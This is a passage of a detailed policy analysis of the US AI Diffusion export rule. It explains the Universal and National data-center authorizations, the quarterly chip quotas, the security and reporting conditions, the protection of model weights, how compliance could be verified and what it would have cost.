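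Malaysia shows how far a host country's plans could exceed the limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. To fill all three gigawatts with AI chips, Universal holders would together have needed about 43 gigawatts of similar AI capacity worldwide. The actual requirement would have been lower, because other companies would have owned some of the Malaysian data centers and ordinary servers would have filled part of the space. But even a third of the Malaysian capacity would have required more than 14 gigawatts in total.

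Defenders could reply that the limits mostly preserved the existing distribution of chips. The Carnegie Endowment points out that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States and that American companies dominated the cloud market. A company with 80 percent of its chips in the United States had plenty of room to expand abroad. This defense is weaker for a company that wanted to concentrate its growth in one foreign country, because it could reach the 7 percent limit there while most of its chips were still in the United States.

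A company with enough of its chips at home could also expand abroad without building more in the United States. For example, a company with 600,000 H100 equivalents at home, 200,000 in other allied countries and 200,000 spread across the middle group could add 100,000 in allied countries and 100,000 in the middle group. Its total would then be 1.2 million, with its home share down to the 50 percent limit and its middle-group share up to the 25 percent limit. Until then, it could make up for a shortage of electricity in the United States by building in Canada or Norway.

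A company could also raise its total without new buildings, because the limits counted computing power instead of electricity or floor space. If a company had 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, half of them at home, and replaced the chips at home with ones twice as powerful, its total would rise to 1.5 million. Its limit in a single middle-group country would then rise from 70,000 to 105,000, enough for the Indian project in the example. The new chips would have to be much more efficient to run on the existing data centers' power supply.

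The Biden administration wanted more data centers built in the United States. On January 14, 2025, the day after BIS released the rule, the president signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order to support their construction. The administration therefore stood to benefit if the limits pushed companies to build at home. The companies faced a risk, because they would have had to accept limits on their foreign business before they knew whether they would have the electricity to run new data centers at home.

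The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later allowed some of the same companies to expand in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-group country, without requiring them to keep any share of their computing power at home. In July 2026, its *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* listed eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, that could receive advanced chips there without a license.

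## The National authorization

The National authorization gave a company a quota of computing power in a single country. Every holder had the same quota regardless of how many chips it owned elsewhere, and the quota was set to rise each quarter until early 2027.

### Who could apply

A company could apply if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the embargoed group. This opened the authorization to American, Japanese and other allied companies, and also to middle-group companies that could not hold Universal status, such as the Indian conglomerate Reliance and the Emirati technology company G42. The data center could be in any country outside the embargoed group. A supplier would report shipments under this authorization with the code C77, according to *New BIS License Types C76*.

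The regulation also allowed a company to apply if it was only "located in" an eligible country. Read literally, this included the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Such an application would almost certainly have failed, because the ownership conditions for both authorizations ruled out Chinese control or influence.

A Singaporean company planning sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and India would have needed three approvals, but each would have come with its own full quota. Middle-group companies could also use the authorization to build in allied countries. SemiAnalysis noted that these companies would need it for any large site there, because the license exception for allied buyers excluded them.

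The owner of the chips applied for the National authorization, as with the Universal one, and the regulation required any separate operator to hold the same status. An Emirati company that hired Microsoft to run its chips might therefore have had to wait for Microsoft to obtain National status for the United Arab Emirates, even if Microsoft already held Universal status.

Approval was less predictable than for the Universal authorization. BIS did not promise National applicants a decision within 30 days, and it reserved the right to set further requirements based on the location's risks.

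The Bureau of Industry and Security also left it unclear whether an applicant needed an agreement between governments. One part of the regulation says that assurances from the host country's government "may be sought" before approval. But the guidelines at the end of the rule require middle-group applicants, though not allied companies, to have an arrangement between the United States and "their government." An Indian company building in India would have known which government this meant, but a Singaporean company building in Malaysia could have needed an arrangement with Singapore, Malaysia or both.

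### The quarterly limits

BIS set the limits in TPP. The H100 equivalents below are rounded.

| Quarter | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
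| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each limit is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, almost the same as the 15,831 that SemiAnalysis calculates for one H100. BIS probably started with round numbers of H100s and converted them. The quota would have grown by 20,000 H100 equivalents a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until early 2027. Each of those later increases would have given a holder as much additional capacity as an entire country was allowed under ordinary licenses for three years.

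The limits applied to the total a company had installed, so a holder with 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. Chips that failed, were moved elsewhere or were resold no longer counted. The preamble indicates that BIS would count exports from January 13, 2025, so chips already in the country apparently did not count toward the quota.

BIS wrote that it had studied how large a cluster developers needed to train the biggest models and how fast those clusters would grow. It then set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the leading clusters. The limit for the end of 2025 fits this description, since xAI had brought its Colossus cluster in Memphis online in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) puts the limit at three times the capacity of Colossus. That multiple is too high if all of xAI's chips there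 count. The lag would have grown during 2027, when the limit stayed the same, unless the leading clusters had stopped growing a year earlier.

The lag did not keep holders below the threshold for controlled models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach it in about a month. As with Universal holders, BIS relied on the separate ban on training such models in the middle group without its permission. If a holder broke the ban, the quota would still have limited how far its models could exceed the threshold.

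### No limit on the number of holders

Under the regulation, National quotas "do not count towards or impact country allocations." BIS also allowed several companies to hold the authorization in the same country, each with a full quota. Four holders in India could together have installed 1.28 million H100 equivalents by 2027, more than 25 times India's allocation for ordinary licenses. BIS did not limit the number of holders, so a country's total would have depended on how many applicants the review committee approved.

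The quotas limited each company's computing power in a given country, which weakens the claim that they kept middle-group countries a generation behind. A government that backed three national companies could have had three times the limit within its borders, although the companies would have had to connect their chips to train a single model on all of them.

The rule also left unclear what counted as one company. It required parents and subsidiaries to be counted together for the small-order and Universal limits, but not for the National quotas. Two subsidiaries of the same conglomerate could have argued that each deserved its own quota, and the committee would have had to decide whether to agree.

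### Why an allied company might choose it

An allied company could choose between the two authorizations. Under the Universal authorization's 7 percent limit, an American company with 200,000 H100 equivalents could put only 14,000 in Malaysia. With National status, it could have 100,000 there at the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027.

The Universal limit exceeded the National quota only for companies with more than about 1.43 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands, had the most reason to consider the National authorization if they wanted a large site in one country.

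The choice could also matter for a larger company such as Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Harithas expected that investment to take Oracle over the 7 percent limit. If Oracle spent half of it on H100s at about $25,000 each, the price implied by Harithas's figures, it would have 130,000 chips in Malaysia. Under the Universal authorization, it would need nearly 1.9 million chips worldwide to stay within the limit. The National quota would have allowed the same 130,000 from the second quarter of 2026.

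Oracle could not have kept its Universal authorization and used a National one only for Malaysia, because the Universal limits covered all the chips it owned. To exceed 7 percent in Malaysia, it would have had to give up the Universal authorization and apply for a separate National one in every other middle-group country where it wanted a large site.

The National quota also avoided one of Oracle's main objections to the Universal limits, because it permitted every company the same number of chips. Oracle complained that under the Universal limits a company could export more chips simply because it had installed more in the United States, even if it used the American chips for gaming. It argued that a given number of chips in a foreign country either posed a risk or did not.

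### A 100,000-chip site in India

Suppose an Indian company plans a data center in India with 100,000 H100s and wants to install 25,000 each quarter of 2025. The chips would cost about $2.5 billion and have a combined TPP of 1.58 billion.

With National status from the start of the year, the company could follow this schedule exactly. Its total would be below the limit in the first three quarters and just within it in the fourth. Its suppliers would not need a license for each shipment, and it would not have to compete with other Indian buyers for the country's allocation. By 2027 it could more than triple the size of the site.

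The company's main risk was the wait for approval. Indian buyers could import chips without a license until May 15, 2025, but BIS had already started counting imports toward the limits in January. SemiAnalysis pointed out that a company that kept buying while its application was pending could use up its small-order limit, or even the country's allocation, and then learn that the committee had rejected the application.

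Under ordinary licenses, the company could not finish the site before 2028. India's entire allocation would cover half of it, and the exception for small orders would add about 5,100 chips over three years. If the Indian government gave the assurances needed to double the allocation, the company would still need about 95 percent of the new total, so BIS would have to license almost nothing to anyone else in India.

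The third possibility was to rent the computing power from a Universal holder. The Indian company would need no authorization of its own and would not have to buy chips. If it had no other advanced chips in India, an American cloud company with 1.43 million H100 equivalents could put all 100,000 there. Two companies half that size could each supply half under the same condition.

The customer could also rent chips in an American company's data centers in Texas or Ireland and use them over the internet, which would avoid the limits on chips in India. This would suit a company that only needed to run or adapt models. It would be less useful to one that had to keep its data in India, or to one that wanted to start its own cloud business, because the American company would own the chips and set the price.

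If the Indian company had already built the data center, it could lease the building to the American company and earn rent. But it could not operate the chips, since the operator of a Universal holder's chips also needed Universal status. As an owner with National status, it could sell computing power to its own customers.

### The same site with newer chips

Nvidia's newer chips had much higher TPP scores, so a fixed quota covered fewer of them. The conversions that Harithas and SemiAnalysis use imply about 36,000 TPP for a B200 (2.3 H100 equivalents) and 60,000 for a GB300 (3.8 H100 equivalents). The table shows roughly how many of each chip the limits allowed.

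| Limit | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| National quota, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| National quota, 2027 | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 |
| Country allocation, 2025 through 2027 | 50,000 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |

If the Indian company chose B200s, it could not install all 100,000 until the fourth quarter of 2026. If it chose GB300s, it could never complete the site under the published limits, because 100,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 6 billion and the highest quota was 5.064 billion. Ordinary licenses would cover only about 13,200 GB300s, even if the company received India's whole allocation.

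A Universal holder would have an easier time if it upgraded all its data centers to GB300s. It would need 1.43 million worldwide to place 100,000 in India, the same ratio as with H100s. The percentage limits rose with the computing power of a company's chips, while the National limits stayed at the levels BIS set in January 2025.

Harithas describes the limits as shrinking. He notes that AI hardware performance has doubled about every 1.9 years and estimates that the 2027 quota would equal about 41,000 of the chips available by then. The quota allowed almost the same number of H100s at the start of 2025, so the eightfold increase would have added hardly any chips.

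But fewer chips can provide the same computing power. The Indian company planned for 100,000 H100s, and 26,400 GB300s have the same total TPP, so it could do roughly the same work in a smaller building. The fixed quota was a disadvantage only if the company's competitors kept adding computing power, or if it had already paid for a building it could no longer fill.

TPP also overstated the value of the GB300 for some work. The GB300 reaches its highest score, 60,000, with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly to run finished models. With 8-bit numbers, its score is close to the B200's. A company that trained models in 8-bit formats would use up 3.8 H100 equivalents of its quota for a chip that did the work of about 2.3 H100s.

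The largest projects in the middle group would have far exceeded the quota. Reliance had announced plans for a three-gigawatt campus in the Indian state of Gujarat and was expected to fill it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300. At 72 chips and about 130 kilowatts per rack, a full quota of 84,400 GB300s would draw roughly 150 megawatts before cooling, or 5 percent of the campus's planned power. To fill the campus, Reliance would have needed many other authorized companies as tenants, or much higher limits after 2027. BIS had promised only to review the limits each year.

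### Whether the rule was fair to local companies

SemiAnalysis called the rule "unabashedly nationalistic" and argued that BIS had designed it to favor Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies. It called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the companies had gained control of the rules meant to govern them. The size of the National quota is evidence against this. A local company with no other data centers could install 100,000 H100 equivalents in its home country by the end of 2025, while an American company with Universal status needed more than 14 times that number worldwide before it could install as many there.

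The quota was also several times larger than the allocation that a country's other buyers had to share. Harithas thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to benefit because it had already negotiated with Washington over G42 and signed a memorandum on AI cooperation. G42 and its data center company Khazna had near-term plans for 406 megawatts. A full 2027 quota of H100s would draw about 450 megawatts, so a single National authorization could have covered those plans. SemiAnalysis expected G42 to obtain the approvals it needed.

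The case for unfairness is stronger for the approval process. Harithas argues that large American cloud companies already had compliance staff, monitoring systems and security procedures, so many of the conditions would be routine for them. Companies in the middle group more often had cheap Chinese network equipment to replace. Unlike Universal applicants, they also had to name their customers, and they might have needed their government to reach an arrangement with the United States, which could take an amount of time they did not control.

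Delays could be expensive because developers often borrow to build data centers and expect customers to start paying soon after completion. A site for 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts. If the building cost $10 million per megawatt and the developer borrowed the full amount at 8 percent, the interest would be about $9 million a month while the building stood empty. Harithas expected owners in this position to lease their space to American companies instead of waiting for approval.

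He assumed that those companies could move in immediately, but a Universal holder had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center. An Indian owner with an empty building would also have waited six months for an American tenant, unless the tenant had given notice earlier. The difference in approval times would therefore have mattered most if National applications took longer than six months, as they could have if governments had to negotiate first.

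American companies also had an advantage in hosting models. In middle-group countries, holders could store the weights of the most capable closed models only at facilities that allied companies owned or operated. An Indian company with National status could run open models on its chips, but it could not host an American developer's controlled model unless an allied company operated the site. Microsoft could host the same model in its own data center in the same city. A larger chip quota would not have helped the Indian company win customers who wanted that model hosted in India.

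Supporters of the rule could answer that BIS was selecting for security, not nationality. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, described the main goal as putting as much of the world's AI computing power as possible "in data centers that we trust." The National authorization fits this aim because a local company could earn that trust by meeting the conditions. The restriction on model weights fits less well because it excluded companies for being headquartered in middle-group countries, even if their security was as good as Microsoft's.

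The Biden administration also had commercial and political aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Rhodium Group inferred that officials wanted other countries to depend on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. National holders would have served this purpose just as well as American cloud companies, because they would have bought American chips and needed continued American approval to expand.

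Under a National authorization, a local company in the host country would have relied on the United States for future supplies, but it would have owned the chips, employed the engineers and kept the profits. Under a Universal authorization, most of that business would have belonged to an American company. Harithas warned that customers would find it harder to leave the American companies over time, because they would have to move their data, retrain their staff and rebuild their software. Local companies that received approval a year or two later would have had to win those customers back.

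## Ownership, security and reporting conditions

Nearly all the conditions on holders were the same for both authorizations. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* has 19 numbered paragraphs, and only two, on moving chips between countries and on the location percentages, applied only to Universal holders. Most of the conditions specific to National holders are in BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the export regulations on applications. They concerned who used the chips and whether the chips stayed in the country.

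| Condition | Universal authorization | National authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on owners, partners and suppliers from the embargoed group | Yes | Yes |
| Standards for buildings, networks, staff and model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Chip counts twice a year | Yes | Yes |
| Names of customers | No | In the application, then twice a year |
| Ability to check that chips are still in the country | No | Described in the application |
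| Data center in another country | Notice to BIS | Separate application |
| Extra conditions at approval | None | At BIS's discretion |
| Arrangement between governments | Not required | Required for middle-group applicants |

An American company building a data center in Malaysia would therefore have had to name its customers under the National authorization but not under the Universal one, even if the data center and customers were the same. BIS did not explain the difference. It probably expected most National holders to be local companies that its officials knew less well.

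### Headquarters, parents and investors

BIS judged a company's nationality by its headquarters and by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. This made it harder for a Chinese company to obtain chips through a foreign subsidiary, because BIS would also take the parent's nationality into account.

The regulation did not specify how much of a company an investor had to own to count as its parent. A Singaporean company might still have counted as Singaporean if its largest shareholder was a Chinese fund with a 30 percent stake. BIS therefore added a review of foreign ownership, control or influence, taken from *PART 117—NATIONAL INDUSTRIAL SECURITY PROGRAM OPERATING MANUAL (NISPOM)*, the manual for private companies that handle US classified information. The review addressed the threat that an owner, lender or manager could press the company to hand over chips or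 let someone else use them.

A holder, its parents and its subsidiaries had to be free of any such influence from the embargoed group. Officials would consider the company's finances, presumably because a company short of money is easier to buy or pressure. They would also check for counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers, and for any record of passing on technology without permission.

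On paper, this condition was stricter than the practice it came from. The US Defense Department explained in a rule on these reviews that officials evaluate a contractor's foreign ties and then mitigate or negate them as appropriate (DoD, 2014). BIS required applicants to have no such ties to the embargoed group and did not mention mitigation. But it also required holders to report investments from that group, which would make little sense if every investment disqualified them. The review committee would probably have asked whether an investor had any real influence. An applicant with a 5 percent Chinese shareholder could not have known in advance what the committee would decide.

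Authorization holders had to report any shares or rights to acquire shares held by, and any debts owed to, anyone from the embargoed group or on the US government's main lists of restricted parties. Only holders whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in an allied country could leave out any investments, and only those below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower.

For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure is $1 million. In a company worth $3 trillion, that is about one three-millionth of the shares. Listed companies often don't know who holds such small stakes, because people invest through brokers and funds. BIS also required holders to add together the stakes of affiliated investors, and of all agencies of one government. Read literally, the rule gave no exemption to a private Emirati company, or to an Indian one listed mainly in Mumbai, so either would have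 had to report even a single share.

A company that held an authorization remained bound by the answers in its application after approval. For example, if it gained a Chinese investor a year later, it had to tell BIS promptly.

### Military ties and Chinese technology

Holders could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military intelligence organizations. The ban also covered their parent companies, subsidiaries and employees acting in their professional roles. It addressed the risk that a company would share chips or expertise with a foreign army through a business partner.

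The definition of a military end user that BIS cited covers any country's armed forces. Read literally, it would have disqualified an American cloud company with Pentagon contracts. BIS almost certainly meant only the forces of hostile countries, since the question it added for data center applicants named only the group of embargoed countries.

Holders, including those that were not American, also had to follow the Treasury Department's limits on American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. This kept a company from receiving US chips while it financed Chinese AI development. The requirement could have been a serious obstacle in the Gulf, where state investment funds own large technology companies. A fund that was a holder's parent would have had to apply American rules to its own investments in China.

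On suppliers, BIS required holders to show that they had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on three kinds of products:

- advanced AI chips made by companies from the embargoed group, such as Huawei's most powerful ones;
- certain network and encryption equipment made by companies from that group;
- equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, lists as a threat to national security.

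The restrictions on network equipment addressed the threat of spying or sabotage by the manufacturer. A switch handles the data that passes between chips, so a backdoor in it could expose customers' work or model weights. The restriction on AI chips is harder to explain as a security measure, since a Huawei chip in one building poses little danger to Nvidia chips in another. But that restriction would have discouraged large buyers from splitting their orders between American and Chinese suppliers.

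The 2024 application appeared to cover every Chinese-made part. BIS's revised version required the applicant's supply chain plan to cover only the equipment named in the guidelines, which excluded ordinary power supplies and cables. But BIS did not define "dependency". A telecom company with Huawei equipment in its mobile network would have had to ask whether that network counted as one, even if its data center contained no Huawei equipment.

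### FedRAMP High and the security of the building

For basic security, BIS relied on the High level of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets the NIST controls a cloud provider must meet before it can handle US government data. This level is for data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm. Its controls include encryption, access rights, backups and the response to attacks.

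The regulation required a holder's data centers to meet NIST's controls in a way consistent with FedRAMP High. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states this less precisely on its question-and-answer page, as "compliance with FedRAMP High." The data centers also had to meet nine controls that BIS listed separately, including guards at all hours, a staffed security operations center, and tests in which hired intruders try to get into the building.

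An outside assessor had to certify each year that the holder met the FedRAMP controls, but holders did not need FedRAMP authorization, which companies seek in order to sell to US agencies. The FedRAMP office had to recognize the assessor, and the assessor had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. This excluded most local auditors in the middle group of countries. Large American cloud companies already worked with such assessors, although their new sites abroad would still have needed certification.

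BIS added specific measures for the building and the chips. It seldom named the threat behind each one, but the purpose is usually clear.

| Measure | Likely threat |
|---|---|
| No windows in the main server areas | Forced entry or observation from outside |
| Guards on patrol at all hours, or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response | Break-ins |
| Hardware and software to detect tampering | Altered chips or hidden devices |
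| Procedures to prevent seizure of the chips | Confiscation by a host government |
| Tracked shipments and inspection on arrival | Theft or substitution on the way |
| Verifiable disposal of old chips | Secret resale of chips the holder claims to have scrapped |

Some of the construction rules came from Defense Department standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Holders also had to analyze who might attack the site, which weaknesses they could use, and how likely and damaging an attack would be. This gave holders some freedom to fit their defenses to the location.

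The measures would have worked better against thieves than against governments. An eight-chip H100 server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so burglars could not carry off many in 15 minutes. But a private company cannot stop a government from sending soldiers into its data center, and could at best make the chips harder to use, for example by erasing the software that connects them. BIS did not say what kind of procedure it would accept.

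### Staff

BIS set separate rules for staff because an employee with a valid badge can get past most of a building's defenses. Anyone with unescorted access needed vetting. Holders had to exclude people on US sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for an organization on BIS's Entity List or for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. An engineer who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company could still get access after additional checks on any continuing ties.

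BIS based these rules on employment history instead of citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who had spent an entire career at Google would have passed this part of the screening, while a German who had once worked for a Chinese government laboratory would have failed. The rules set no time limit, so a job from 20 years earlier counted as much as a recent one. They also left unclear whether compulsory military service counted as employment, which mattered for engineers from Russia or Iran.

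Holders needed a program to detect insiders who might steal data or help an outsider get in, including technicians who passed the initial check and later came under pressure. An employer can look for warning signs such as unusual downloads, but it has limited means of confirming what work a foreign applicant did many years ago. American companies would have had the same difficulty as local ones with staff they hired in the host country.

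### Model weights

The strictest technical rules protected the weights of controlled models from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has one terabyte of weights. A thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, less than the response time for a perimeter alarm.

Holders had to keep these weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. They also had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, work out how fast each one needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and block anything faster. A customer's chatbot session needs to send only text, for example, so a sudden transfer of many gigabytes would exceed the limit even if an attacker had a valid password.

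An interface needed further protection if it was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. For the one-terabyte model, that threshold is

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A chatbot that sends each user 200 characters a second would reach this rate with about 320 people using it at once, so nearly any commercial service for a controlled model would have exceeded it. BIS allowed such a service only through a narrow interface with defined functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). Holders also had to secure the interface against attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers.

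BIS did not specify which version of the weights to measure. Developers can often compress a model to half a byte per parameter with a modest loss of quality. A thief would then need to take only half a terabyte to steal a model with one trillion parameters, which would lower the threshold to about 32,000 bytes a second. A careful holder would have based its calculation on the smallest useful version.

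Allied companies that used the license exception to store controlled weights in middle-group countries had to meet the same baseline, AI security and staff standards. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, this applied whether or not the site belonged to a validated end user. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a strict standard for validated sites would have achieved little if developers could keep the same weights at a less secure site.

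The largest gap was that the guidelines let holders store controlled weights at sites that did not yet meet the standards, provided the sites would meet them by January 2026, when the standards took effect. This gave operators time to rebuild their systems, but it did not fit well with the Bureau of Industry and Security's argument that a single leak could be impossible to reverse.

### What holders could do with the chips

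Holders could not train controlled models in middle-group countries without permission. They also could not rent chips to a company from outside the allied group to train such models, even if the chips were in the United States. An American cloud company, for example, could not have let an Indian customer train a controlled model in its US data centers.

The rule allowed fine-tuning of a controlled model if it took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model at the control threshold, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a week of computing on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed. This left room for substantial local adaptation. BIS did not say whether the limit applied to each round of fine-tuning or to all rounds combined. If it applied to each round, a developer could have made much larger changes.

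Holders could still run finished models for customers, and BIS said it would restrict this only if it imposed equivalent limits on data centers in the United States. That promise mattered commercially because most customers want to use models rather than train them.

Holders were also responsible for preventing certain uses of their equipment, including weapons work that other export rules prohibit, support for the embargoed group's armed forces, and censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression. This duty included checking their customers. An Emirati cloud company, for example, might have had to refuse a contract with its own country's police if the work amounted to arbitrary surveillance. BIS did not explain how a company should decide whether its government's surveillance was arbitrary when that government had the power to close the company.

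### Reports, inspections and revocation

Holders had to file two reports twice a year. On January 15 and July 15, they had to send BIS an inventory of what they had received under the authorization, with delivery dates. National holders also had to list their current customers. On February 1 and August 1, all holders had to account for the advanced chips at each facility, including those of their parents and subsidiaries. This report included chips awaiting installation and any the company had lost, scrapped, moved or resold.

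Unlike the 2024 reports, the inventory reports did not have to cover the use of computing power or customers' activities. Holders had to keep logs of how people used the models and systems, but BIS would see the logs only if it asked.

The paragraph on the February and August reports also appears to contain a mistake. It opens by requiring a complete account of every facility, but a double negative in its detailed list limits the count of installed chips to allied countries. This leaves out the middle group of countries, which was BIS's main concern. BIS could have relied on the opening words, and another part of the paragraph requires a total for chips in both groups.

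Holders had to keep their records for five years and allow American officials to inspect their documents and buildings. They also had to monitor their own compliance and notify BIS if they failed to meet a condition. A company that discovered a missing server, for example, would have had to report it and could have lost its validated end user status as a result.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an authorization in whole or in part. Grounds included breaking any condition and refusing to cooperate with an audit. A National holder could also lose its status through no fault of its own if either government ended their arrangement. A department that disagreed with the review committee's decision could appeal to a more senior committee.

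After a violation, BIS could revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide, refuse it export licenses, and seek other penalties under US law. For a Universal holder, one serious violation in Malaysia could have stopped deliveries to Poland. The regulation set no scale of penalties, so BIS could have revoked a company's status for a late report as well as for selling chips to a Chinese company.

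A company whose authorization was revoked would have kept the chips it had but lost its easy access to new ones. That would have been a strong threat to an operator that planned to expand or needed to replace its chips every few years. It would have had much less effect on a government that had seized a data center for one urgent project.

### One operator's first year

Suppose the Indian company with plans for 100,000 H100s applied for the National authorization in February 2025, and the rule stayed in force. Its application would describe its owners, customers, suppliers and security plans. If another company owned the building and provided the guards, the applicant would have to identify that company and obtain written assurances from it. BIS could also send officials to the site before the committee voted.

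The Indian and American governments would meanwhile have to reach an arrangement. If they did so by May, the company might receive its approval letter in early June and could show it to suppliers at once. Before the first delivery, the company would have to give each supplier a signed certificate about how it would use the chips. The company and each supplier would also agree in writing on how the supplier would give notice of shipments.

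The first 25,000 chips arrive in late June. The company inspects them, checks them against the shipping records, and has 30 days to report any theft or tampering. On July 15 it sends BIS its first inventory and customer list. On August 1 it sends the first full account of its chips, including any that its parent owns in other countries.

During the autumn the company prepares for the security deadline by vetting its staff, isolating the systems that could give access to controlled weights, and bringing in a FedRAMP assessor. On January 15, 2026, the second inventory and customer list are due, and the baseline, AI security and staff standards take effect. The second chip account is due on February 1. By then the chips have been running for about seven months, and for most of that time their building did not have to meet those standards.

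Suppose 1,000 chips, which cost $25 million new, fail during the year. The company may subtract them from its quota and buy replacements, but it must be able to prove what happened to the failed ones. Without this requirement, it could report working chips as broken and sell them to a buyer in China.

A Universal holder would have reported on the same schedule, but it would have given 180 days' notice of a new building instead of submitting customer lists.

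### What BIS could and could not check

BIS would have had good information about deliveries. The separate export codes for the two authorizations would have identified shipments from the United States. Many AI servers go directly from factories in Asia to the customer. For those, BIS required the reexporter to report the buyer, destination, quantity and value twice a year, on the same dates that the holder reported its inventory. Officials could have compared what suppliers said they had sent with what the holder said it had received.

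Inspectors could check that the chips were still there without counting all of them. The Indian company's first 25,000 chips would fill 3,125 servers with eight chips each. If 2 percent of the servers were missing and an inspector checked 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap would be about 95 percent:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors could also look for windows and banned network equipment, test the alarms, and read the assessor's certificate. But the reporting rules did not require serial numbers, so an operator with two sites and advance notice of a visit could have moved servers between them and shown the same ones twice. Serial numbers and simultaneous visits would have made this much harder.

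Visits also depended on the host government's cooperation, because a company cannot authorize American officials to carry out official duties in another country, even if it invites them into its data center. China had withheld that cooperation under the original VEU program. National applicants from the middle group needed an arrangement between governments, which could provide for visits. Universal holders also promised access, but BIS did not require any arrangement with the countries where they built.

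Between visits, National holders might have been able to check a chip's location electronically. BIS asked National applicants how they would verify that chips had not left the country, and suggested measuring the time a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 kilometers a second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

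If a chip responds to a server within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 500 kilometers away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. This test would work well for a site in central India but would be of little use in southern Malaysia, which is so close to Singapore that moving a chip across the border would change the signal time by only a fraction of a millisecond.

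The check also works only if the chip itself responds, because otherwise a computer in India could respond for a chip in China. To prevent this, the chip would need a secret key that nobody could copy, but BIS did not require one. BIS asked applicants only to describe what they could do and set no standard for accuracy or for how often they should check.

The use of chips was much harder to verify than their location. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a company with an innocuous name, without moving any chips. A National holder's customer list would include that company but might not reveal who was behind it.

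Usage logs could have helped enforce the ban on training. Performing 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a controlled model, takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of full speed. A customer that had used far fewer hours could not have trained a controlled model at that site, and officials would have had reason to question one near that total. But a customer could have divided the work among several cloud companies, and heavy use could have come from running a popular finished model. To distinguish such use from training, officials would have needed more detailed records than the regular reports contained.

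Theft of model weights would have been the hardest violation to detect after the fact, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a stolen chip is missing from its rack. If the intruder also altered the logs, an inspection months later might find nothing wrong. Reports and visits would rarely have revealed a theft in time, so BIS was right to put most of its effort into preventing it.

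### What compliance would have cost

Much of the expense would have been the same for a small data center as for a large one. A guard post staffed at all hours requires 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time guards. The assessor, security engineers and insider threat program would also have been largely fixed costs.

Suppose these items cost $20 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of the price of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, which cost $2.5 billion, but 16 percent at a site with 5,000, which cost $125 million. The smaller site's operator could avoid the expense by staying within the annual limit for small orders and expanding over three years. The security conditions therefore favored large sites, whichever authorization the operator held.

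Replacing equipment could have cost more than guards and audits. Chinese companies make many of the optical modules that connect AI chips, and a holder would have had to check whether each model was in a banned category. A company that found banned modules after building its network would have paid for the parts twice and lost operating time while replacing them.

For a large new site, delay was probably the greater expense. A developer that borrowed to build for 100,000 H100s would pay about $9 million a month in interest, reaching $20 million in just over two months. A company could reduce the risk of delay by designing the building to FedRAMP High from the start and choosing approved suppliers. It had much less control over how long the committee would take to review its investors, or when its government would reach an arrangement with Washington.

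## The dispute over the country groups, January to May 2025

The rule's critics objected to the limits on the middle group of countries, which included American allies, large trading partners and much of the developing world. They mostly accepted that the United States should keep its most advanced chips from China. The argument depended heavily on whether chips were reaching China through the middle-group countries, and on whether buyers there would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not get enough American chips. Evidence from 2026 supports firmer answers to both questions than anyone had at the time.

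### The case for controls outside China

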